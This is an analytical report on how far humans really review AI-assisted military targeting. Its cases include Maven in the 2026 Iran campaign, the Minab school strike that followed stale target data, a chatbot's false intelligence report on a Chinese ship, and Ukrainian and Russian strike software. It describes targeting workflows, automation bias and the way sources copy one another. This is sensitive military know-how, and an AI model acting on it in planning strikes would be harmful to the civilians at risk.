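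The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Maven proposed more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, but gives no source for the number. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003.

| Targets | Number | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
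| Daily capacity before language models | about 1,000 | An official, to Manson |
| Daily capacity with language models | up to 5,000 | An official, to Manson |
| Proposed on the first day | more than 1,000 | NDTV |
| Struck in the first 24 hours | more than 1,000 | US Central Command |
| Struck in the first 96 hours | more than 2,000 | Defense officials, cited by Terrill |
| Struck by 26 March | more than 9,000 | Manson, to Mosley |
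| Struck in the first 38 days | more than 13,000 | The White House, cited by Klare |

Comparing the 1,000 targets proposed with the 1,000 struck can't show whether anyone rejected a proposed target. Both figures are minimums, and Maven may not have proposed every target that US forces hit. Planners had presumably listed many fixed Iranian sites before the war, and Manson told Hendrix that hitting 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

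A commentary in War on the Rocks divides the first 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That would be the review time only if one person had made all the decisions on that day. Twenty people working round the clock would have had nearly 29 minutes per decision, and staff could have reviewed some of the fixed sites months earlier. The pace also fell after the first day. Newsmax cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

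How Maven's capacity affects review therefore depends on how many people review the targets, and none of these accounts includes that number.

### What is known about the reviewers

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on the screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Kraus quotes a similar line from Manson's book, where an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato".

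One soldier's account can't show how common this was, and it is unclear what he was accepting. If he was confirming that objects were tanks, as the soldiers at Fort Liberty did, somebody else still had to approve a strike. He may also have been right nearly every time, since it doesn't take long to recognize a tank in a clear picture. But like the Patriot crews, he could not see why the system had classified an object the way it did.

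Supporters argue that the system makes review easier. It labels every piece of data, so investigators can trace a decision afterwards and headquarters can follow what front-line staff are doing. Manson's sources also said that much of the old delay came from phone calls and from staff switching between separate computers. That time was not spent checking targets, so removing the delay could leave more time for checking.

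This is a good argument for the software, but it depends on whether commanders use the time they save to examine each target for longer or to strike more targets. When Stanley praised Maven in September 2026, he cited the 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The record of each decision is useful to an investigator after a bad strike, but it helps the approver only if he opens it before approving the target.

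Officials have described the human role in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools sift through data in seconds so that leaders can make smarter decisions faster. Central Command has also said that AI cuts some processes from days or hours to seconds, which is much less worrying for sorting data than for approving a strike. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call. Manson told Hendrix that Pentagon policy does not require this. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which she thinks implies something closer to supervision.

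She also said that outsiders could not judge whether the military's vetting was adequate unless it disclosed how long staff spend on each decision, how many sources they use to corroborate a target, and how they vet it. The public statements by Cooper, Stanley and the White House include none of this. They also don't give the number of nominations reviewers rejected or the share lawyers examined. According to Newsmax, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

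Manson describes the legal decision to strike as a separate stage, which the military has not automated. This is somewhat reassuring, but the lawyer still relies on the target package, which Maven now helps to fill in. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that AI should not replace checks on proportionality and the rules of engagement. The article also describes AI's place in the Army's targeting doctrine as underdeveloped.

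The military has reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy could exploit a detailed account of how it vets targets. But publishing a single rejection rate for the first 38 days would reveal little to Iran, and it would be better evidence of real review than another assurance that humans decide. The White House has said that all 13,000 targets were legitimate, although strikes on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab.

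### The dispute with Anthropic

The meaning of "appropriate" also came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon answered that it already had a policy on autonomous weapons. Manson told Bateman that the two sides seemed close to a deal, and that the talks were partly about what level of human oversight or judgment was appropriate. When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal employees to stop using Anthropic's products and called for the products to be removed from military technology within six months.

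Anthropic's condition on weapons would have done little to ensure that people reviewed recommended targets carefully. It ruled out weapons that attack without a human decision, but Claude was already helping with everything up to that decision. A commander who approved every nomination without reading it would have met the condition. Anthropic also couldn't see every classified use of its model, according to Manson, so it had no way to check how carefully anyone reviewed targets before approving them.

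The court case was still going on in April 2026. Klare reported in May that the Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role. Replacing Claude with another language model would not by itself give reviewers more time.

### Maven in October 2026

Maven has spread quickly since the war began. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that more than 100,000 people were using it, up from about 50,000 in January. On 1 October the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands, including the reserves. The Pentagon's contract with Palantir now has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

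In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record (a formal, long-term acquisition programme) by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. It is unclear whether they met the deadline.

Many of the 100,000 users probably have nothing to do with approving strikes. Marines, for example, also use Maven to file situation reports. Officials have announced the total number of users, but not how many review targets.

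## Errors in the data beneath the recommendation

A reviewer can follow every step of the procedure and still approve a wrong target if the record behind the target folder is false. This appears to have happened in the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The site had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and American records still listed it as military years after it became a school.

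The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Its main sources are officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously and said they were limited in what they could share. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

### How a school stayed on the target list

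Satellite images show that the school was walled off from the base, though analysts date the work slightly differently. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Amnesty International's finding that the wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a public website, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

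The American record did not keep up with these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of possible targets, with an agency responsible for updating each entry. For Minab, that was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person who described the process to The Washington Post. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a database from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry, with an automated replacement years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

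One analyst did notice the changes at Minab and in 2019 logged remarks about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the remarks never reached commanders. It is unclear whether the analyst called the building a school or only recorded the construction. Staff reviewed the site several times without updating its entry.

There were also general warnings about old data. The Government Accountability Office criticised the database's long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, says he has argued since then that the biggest challenge is supplying current, accurate data. The published accounts of the inquiry mention no separate warning about Minab shortly before the strike, so the 2019 note is the closest thing to such a warning.

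### From the database to the missile

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry.

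Someone who followed the procedure correctly from that point might have found nothing wrong. An IRGC naval facility fitted the commander's aims, and a lawyer whose folder described the building as military would have had little reason to object. Checking the no-strike list would have helped only if the school was on it, which cannot be determined from the published accounts.

The checks most likely to catch an error in the entry were optional. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting, a second look at the underlying intelligence. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for first-day targets. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which cuts had reduced to one person, did not review the site, although such reviews had become routine. The officials from the inquiry blamed the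 missing review on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. It is uncertain whether the team would have caught the mistake, but its usual work included finding out which civilians were near a target.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10.45 in the morning, but a father told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile struck. A ship's crew firing at distant coordinates can't see the building, so those who launched the missiles were unlikely to notice parents collecting their children.

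### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll range from just over 150 to 180, and the United States has not confirmed any of them. The most detailed count, from Minab's general prosecutor, includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) gives a range of early Iranian figures, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports the findings of a United Nations fact-finding mission.

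| Deaths | Who gave the figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 168 to 180 | Iranian authorities, March | Fox News |
| At least 175 | Iranian state media, March | The Washington Post |
| At least 168 | UN and Iranian officials, March | Livingstone |
| 156, including 120 pupils | Minab's general prosecutor, early April | DeCamp |
| More than 150, including at least 123 children | Bloomberg, September | Los Angeles Times |
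| More than 150 | UN fact-finding mission, September | Hindustan Times |

Iranian officials were still giving a figure above 175 in July, three months after the prosecutor's lower count. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News that only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed the numbers, and asked why boys would have been in a girls' school. But the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead, and the father who spoke to the Post lost two sons, though a local media organisation with government ties was present at his interview. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) gives some independent support, because its researchers matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets.

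### What part AI played

People suspected AI within days, but the news outlet Semafor soon published a different explanation. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. Minab would have been a deliberate target from a list the United States had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

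Other reporting in March did not establish whether Maven had a role in the school strike. The Washington Post found that Maven had suggested and ranked targets and supplied coordinates while planners prepared the campaign. But a former senior defence official cautioned the newspaper against assuming that Maven was involved, because the facility was probably on an older list. Central Command declined to comment, citing the investigation.

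Six months later, the officials from the inquiry said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by failing to look for a problem because the software raised no alert.

Palantir responded that it isn't responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users' understanding of such tools often differs from what the contracts specify. Even if a contract can settle who is liable for an old entry, an officer using the software may not know whether it has checked the entry's age.

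These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Nobody in them claims that Maven created the false entry, which people had failed to correct for years. They disagree about whether the software made staff less likely to notice it. The officials from the inquiry are better placed to judge that than Albergotti's sources, who were largely describing how the process normally works. But the officials' account does not show that the school would have been spared without Maven. The Minab site was already a high-priority target, and the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing happened without such software.

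In September 2026, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons demanded unrestricted access for inspectors general to investigate. In a letter to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, they cited "public reports of an AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data" at Minab and asked whether there had been other significant failures unknown to the public. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures. All three hold senior posts on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, but the passage on Minab relies on press reports, so it is a reason to investigate and not further evidence about Maven.

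Much of the press coverage also relies on anonymous officials. The Hindustan Times and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* both describe over-reliance on AI, but both are summarising Bloomberg, so their accounts come from the same group of officials and are not separate confirmation.

### What the inquiry has published

By mid-October 2026, the military had published no findings on the Iran school strike. Reuters and the *New York Times* reported in early March that a preliminary review had found the United States probably responsible. Hegseth then announced a formal inquiry under a general from outside Central Command. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

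Officials say the full report has been almost complete for several months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers have told some Pentagon staff that it will not appear until after the elections at the earliest, though nobody has made a final decision on timing. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. A House defence bill would require it to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon called the inquiry unfinished.

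The administration has disputed basic facts about the strike. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Cooper, who ordered the inquiry, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. Human Rights Watch had said in March that nobody had presented evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. If Cooper is right, the base explains planners' interest in the area but not why a missile hit the school.

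The UN mission found in September reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

The public still does not know who approved the target, how long anyone examined it, or what the folder contained. One Washington Post source said officials had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether planners had mistaken the school for it.

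### The Chinese ship that US forces did not board

In another case during the war, American officials caught a false intelligence report in time. The report, which circulated across the military that spring, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

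According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's report, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, a format that military decision-makers are used to trusting.

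Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials decided to check the report. According to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, they examined the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. The accounts do not name these officials or explain what made them suspicious. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the manifest originated, responded to its questions.

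Review worked in this case, because people went back to the evidence behind the report and the operation stopped. But this happened very late, after the report had passed through normal channels without anyone noticing the mistake. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. A few careful people may therefore have done more than any procedure to stop the operation.

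Some veteran intelligence officials think AI has put pressure on analysts to publish intelligence reports faster, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting. Several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough.

The ship had several advantages over the school. It was a single target, and a mistake risked a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state, so senior people had a strong reason to check again. The report about the ship made a startling new claim, whereas the Minab entry was old and routine. Even if the boarding had gone ahead, the crew sent aboard could have inspected the cargo, while a missile strike allows no inspection. These differences make it hard to say how much the lower volume helped. Still, it is difficult to imagine officials giving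 the same attention to each of a thousand targets in a day.

### When sources copy one another

In the Minab case, a reviewer might have seen the same classification in the database, on Maven's map and in the target folder. If the map and the folder took the classification from the database, there was only one source, though it would have looked like three in agreement.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 90 per cent of nominations are right before anyone checks them, so the odds are 9 to 1. Any one source confirms 95 per cent of the right nominations but also 20 per cent of the wrong ones. If several sources all confirm a nomination, then

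odds after = odds before × (chance they all confirm a right target ÷ chance they all confirm a wrong one)

With three independent sources, the chance that all confirm a right target is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. For a wrong target it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. The odds that a target confirmed by all three is right rise to about 965 to 1, so roughly one in every 1,000 such targets is wrong.

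If two of the sources copied the third, their agreement adds no evidence. The odds that a target is correct rise only to about 43 to 1, so about 23 in every 1,000 of these targets are wrong. The reviewer sees three confirmations in both cases and cannot tell the cases apart without knowing where each source got its information. A rule that requires two or three sources is therefore of little use unless someone traces where their information came from.

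A false report can also gain apparent support quickly. If a second analyst had summarised the report on the Chinese ship before anyone checked it, commanders would have had two documents describing nuclear components, both based on one chatbot's mistake.

### Old records and new images

The simplest way to find an outdated entry is to compare it with something more recent. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the Minab strike was seven years old. The 2015 instruction on estimating civilian harm normally allowed imagery up to 90 days old. It is unclear whether planners also used the old imagery to estimate civilian harm, or whether the newer edition of the instruction has the same limit.

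But if the image was seven years old at the time of the strike, as reported, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the football pitch were already there. That would make it recent enough to raise doubts about the entry. Someone still had to compare the image with the entry and ask why a naval facility had play markings on the ground.

According to Albergotti, people usually look over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Under this practice, staff use the tool best suited to finding a change only after a person has spotted something odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison at Minab.

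Speed makes it less likely that anyone will compare a target's entry with old and new images. Suppose that each comparison takes half an hour and that 20 analysts each work eight hours a day (these figures are invented). They could check 1,000 targets in a little over three days. If they had only the last day before the attack, they could check 320, and the other 680 would go forward with whatever errors their entries contained. Three people familiar with American vetting told The Washington Post that the vetting of older targets may not have been updated, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Yet the wall at Minab had been visible for about a decade, so analysts could have made the comparison long before the order to attack.

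Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that software could have prevented the strike, though there are no published figures on how many errors the function misses or how many false alarms it raises. Some targeting specialists also want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, which can expose a false entry because they don't draw on the target database. At Minab, a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. A program that compared the entry only with Maven's map and a target folder, both made from that entry, would find no inconsistency.

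## Targeting software in the Russia–Ukraine war

In the war that Russia began with its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the person attacking a target often watches it on live video, whereas the crew that fired on the Minab school could not see it. Both armies use software that sends what one drone detects to whoever can attack.

Much of this software only moves data faster, although people often call all of it artificial intelligence. If a program passes a soldier's map marker to a gun crew, the soldier made any mistake in identifying the target. But a program that uses machine learning to recognise a vehicle in a video makes the identification itself, and a human reviewer may accept it too readily.

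### Which tools use machine learning

Ukrainian forces share targets through Delta, a digital map that soldiers can open on a phone, tablet or laptop. *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), traces it to a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka. In 2014 the group found that drone intelligence had to pass through a chain of radio calls to reach the artillery, and by then the target had often gone. The map itself needs no machine learning, because a person marks an object and other users see it. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered all levels of the armed forces to use Delta, according to *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU* (Rozouvan).

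Avengers uses machine learning to examine live video in Vezha, Delta's streaming module, and mark probable vehicles and weapons. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that Avengers identifies 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in a video and can detect a single item in 2.2 seconds. The 70 per cent figure does not measure what share of the program's alerts are correct.

The military has used Kropyva, an Android mapping app from another volunteer group, since the earlier fighting in the Donbas region. A soldier marks an enemy position on a tablet, and the app sends it to nearby guns and helps coordinate their fire, Cooper explains in *….and now something entirely different…*. GIS Arta, which does a similar job, collects data from drones, smartphones and rangefinders and sends each request for fire to the nearest available weapon, according to *UKRAINE CONFLICT*, a defence magazine article from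 June 2022. People have called it "Uber for artillery" because choosing the nearest gun is like choosing the nearest taxi. Neither description mentions machine learning, which these tasks don't require.

Palantir's role is harder to establish. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes the company's work with Ukraine's armed forces as a mutually beneficial partnership. American forces have also helped Ukraine with Maven, which recognises objects and moves data. But Méheut and Konovalova's account of a Ukrainian command post does not mention Palantir's software, and it is unclear how many targets pass through that software.

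### One vehicle, from video to strike

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American command that assists Ukraine, gives the clearest account of the whole process. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he urges the US Army to buy Delta but also describes its weaknesses.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a Russian lorry. The drone's operator may notice it first. Avengers may also detect it and alert someone elsewhere who is following many feeds. That person looks at the video and classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, for example as "car", "howitzer" or "unknown". The lorry then appears in Delta with its coordinates, the time, an image and the name or handle of the person who reported it. An intelligence cell may correct the entry later, and anyone with a question can message the drone's crew.

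A commander decides whether to attack and with what. If the weapon is a piloted drone, its pilot sees the lorry through the drone's camera on the way in and can still turn away. Up to four people may have looked at this target: the reconnaissance operator, the person who confirmed the alert, the commander and the pilot. The reconnaissance and attack drones film it separately, so a false entry in Delta would not automatically mislead the pilot. Artillery crews cannot see the target this way, although the reconnaissance operator can keep watching while they fire.

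The commander's check can come earlier than this sequence suggests. In Andreasen's example, before the vehicle appears, the commander responsible for the area has already delegated the authority to act. The commander has approved a kind of target in a given place, so the people watching the video have to judge whether this lorry is that kind of target. Delegation makes sense when a lorry may drive under trees within minutes, but it also makes a record of the commander's approval weak evidence that anyone checked the lorry.

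Méheut and Konovalova watched a similar sequence in an underground command post. Coloured frames marked objects on the screens: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange when it was hard to tell friend from foe. A red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer entered his coordinates, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the strike location and video to two other units. Méheut and Konovalova do not mention a separate approval before the launch, though a commander may have given one in advance.

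### The claimed time savings

Most of the published figures compare the new tools with radio calls and hand-copied coordinates. One, from a NATO official, appears in Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”*. The Russian figure comes from *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

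| What people timed | Before, or without the software | With the software | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian report of an enemy position to first artillery round | at least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | A battalion chief of staff, to Méheut and Konovalova |
| Some responses to requests for fire through GIS Arta | 20 minutes | under a minute | Unnamed reports, cited by *UKRAINE CONFLICT* |
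| Preparing a PzH 2000 howitzer to fire | 20 minutes (German and Dutch forces) | 50 seconds (Ukrainian forces) | A NATO official, in Euromaidan Press |
| Russian drone detection to artillery impact | hours | a few minutes | CSIS |

These figures describe different intervals, so they don't show which tool is fastest. They come from users, allies and outside researchers, and none includes the number of wrong targets before and after the change. Still, the main time savings seem to come from removing steps that didn't protect anyone. For example, having three radio operators repeat a grid reference before it reached the gunner didn't check the target's identity. The faster process does leave less time for someone outside it to object, and witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may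 move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What differs from Gaza

The main difference from Gaza is that many targets in Ukraine are objects, such as howitzers, so a reviewer with a clear picture can check the software's answer by looking. A reviewer could not confirm by looking at a man in Gaza that he belonged to Hamas's military wing. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025. Nearly 240,000 of them, or 29 per cent, were on Russian personnel. Most of the others were on objects, including 62,000 light vehicles, 29,000 heavy vehicles and 32,000 drones.

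Near the front line, the same software will also be right more often than in a crowded city, because few civilians move about in the open and a person or vehicle is therefore much more likely to be military.

This advantage shrinks as the dangerous area grows. The zone along the front where drones hunt is now 18 to 24 miles wide, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). An area that wide can contain roads, as well as villages where some people still live. A car ten miles behind the line is harder to classify than a tank beside a trench, because its shape doesn't show whether the driver is a soldier or a civilian.

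Live video also shows what a person is doing now, which no database can. This matters because the law of war forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering. The Post describes a drone video in which a Russian infantryman throws up his hands and begins to run before the video ends. The newspaper calls his reaction panic, which may be right, but the pilot had only moments to distinguish panic from surrender. An image-recognition program that correctly labels the man a Russian soldier has not determined whether he is surrendering.

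The last difference is quick feedback. A second drone usually films the result, and Delta keeps a history of each object. One officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the record of a Russian howitzer, which included when it was first spotted, which Ukrainian units had attacked it, and how often. A crew can learn within minutes that it has missed or hit a decoy, which reviewers in Gaza may seldom have been able to do. The feedback is weaker when the target is a person, because a video of a body may not show whether the person was a soldier or had tried to surrender.

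These favourable conditions won't necessarily hold if the software is used elsewhere. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, reports that a British-Ukrainian agreement will give Britain access to the data for training its own models. A model trained to find Russian armour in Ukrainian fields may be much less accurate in a different place, against an enemy who uses civilian trucks.

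### Thirty video feeds for one person

The number of strikes would overwhelm a single targeting office. Troops entered more than 200,000 drone hits in Delta in June 2026, or over 6,600 a day, according to *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. That is nearly three times the daily average for 2025, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same strikes.

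But hundreds of units share this work, and every piloted attack needs a pilot, so more people look at targets when Ukraine flies more of these attacks. This makes the Ukrainian total less alarming than it first appears. Neither Lavender nor Maven has such a link between the number of strikes and the number of reviewers.

The link is weaker for the people who confirm detections. In Andreasen's account, one operator's dashboard shows 30 live feeds, chosen from a larger pool. An operator who divided their attention equally would watch each feed for two seconds a minute. In practice, the operator relies on Avengers to raise alerts, and the ministry's figure implies that Avengers misses three items in ten. If the operator stops looking at feeds without alerts, the missed items may go unseen, which would be an error of omission.

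Software that alerts operators to possible targets is probably better than none. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that Avengers reduces mistakes caused by fatigue, and a program can plausibly monitor many feeds more steadily than a tired soldier. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Avengers was identifying up to 12,000 pieces of equipment a week in September 2024. That is up to about one every 50 seconds across the entire front, which is manageable if many operators share the alerts. There are no published figures for how evenly the alerts are distributed among operators, how long operators look at each one, or how many they reject.

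A person reviewing another crew's video also doesn't know what that crew saw before the alert. The crew may have spent an hour watching a van deliver food to a house, while the reviewer sees only a van beside a suspected position. The reviewer can ask the crew through Delta, but asking takes time. Andreasen warns that an old coordinate or weak identification can send a drone to the wrong place even if it flies perfectly. He recommends that American units practise with outdated tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting classifications and decoys.

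### Points for confirmed hits

Since 2024, Ukraine has also rewarded drone units through the Army of Drones Bonus scheme. Units earn points for killing or disabling Russian soldiers and for destroying equipment, and spend them on drones and other equipment in a government online market. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency that created it, told the Post.

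The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) reports that the number of units participating in the scheme rose from 95 in August 2025 to 400 by early November. About 95 per cent of drone units had joined by April 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent (2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026) records that units had by then ordered and received more than 181,000 items through the market that year.

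Officials keep the full list of point values secret, but a minister said in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points. That autumn the government doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, and a unit now earns twice as many points for an enemy drone pilot as for an infantryman. Hrytseniuk said the change was a response to conditions on the battlefield, where Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups of infantry forward. Ukrainian officials later reported that drones had killed or disabled more than 35,200 Russian soldiers in one month. The Post attributes the toll partly to the new incentive and partly to Russia's high-casualty infantry assaults, but nobody has separated the two effects.

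Unlike older quota systems such as the body counts in Vietnam, the scheme requires at least two supporting videos for each claim, so a unit can't earn points just by reporting a number. A verifier who watches the videos could also notice a civilian car or a man with his hands up. The scheme would then provide the independent checks after strikes that other armies lack.

However, the verifiers see the videos only after the attack, and the published rules cover how to prove a hit. The ministry has not said how many claims it rejects, or whether it penalizes units for hitting the wrong target. A crew that decides not to attack a person it is unsure about earns no points, and fewer points mean fewer drones for its own defense. The pilot therefore has an incentive to attack when no one else can still stop the attack.

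The reward for destroying targets may also influence earlier checks. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says it has extended the points to reconnaissance missions. If the people who identify a target share in the reward for destroying it, they have a reason to identify an unclear figure as a soldier. None of the published accounts shows that crews have attacked civilians for points, or that anyone outside the military has audited the videos. The Post could not verify the videos it saw.

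### Russian targeting software

Russia's most widespread known system, a pair of linked programs called Glaz and Groza, also moves data more than it interprets images. CSIS describes how the programs, whose developers are unknown, direct artillery. A drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz works out the coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a teammate's tablet. Groza then uses standard firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun, and a fire direction officer sends the result to the crew. After the first round lands, the drone operator marks the impact and Groza adjusts the aim.

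People make different decisions at several points in this process. The drone operator decides what the target is. The fire direction officer receives a map position and firing instructions, and CSIS mentions no separate step in which that officer confirms the identification. If the operator mistakes a farm vehicle for a mortar carrier, the officer's approval may not catch the error. The operator keeps watching and can correct the mistake between rounds if he notices it.

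*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a second CSIS study, describes a similar chain for the Lancet, a Russian attack drone. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target and passes its coordinates and image to the Lancet. The manufacturer has promoted the Lancet's AI, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one celebrated strike thought a person had steered the drone to the end.

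Russia is also trying to build a system closer to Delta. Its defence minister announced one called Svod in August 2025 and promised trials that autumn, after an earlier system had failed to work reliably in the field. In mid-2025 he ordered a database of drone strikes that links each operator's videos to a personal number. The database could expose false claims and repeated mistakes, but it could also pressure operators to produce hits, depending on what their superiors reward.

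Russian doctrine leaves decisions to human commanders, as American and Israeli rules do, but there is much less evidence of how this works in practice. Bondar relied on official documents, state media, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists. CSIS thinks one of the defence ministry's videos of the new software was most likely part of a propaganda effort. In these studies, Israeli officers described their own reviews but no Russian officers did, so the known Russian workflow shows where a person could reject a target but not how often anyone does.

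### After the link is lost

Both armies jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots, often just as a drone nears its target. Engineers have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot selects a target and a machine-vision program on the drone follows it through the last part of the flight. Both countries have worked on this technology since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

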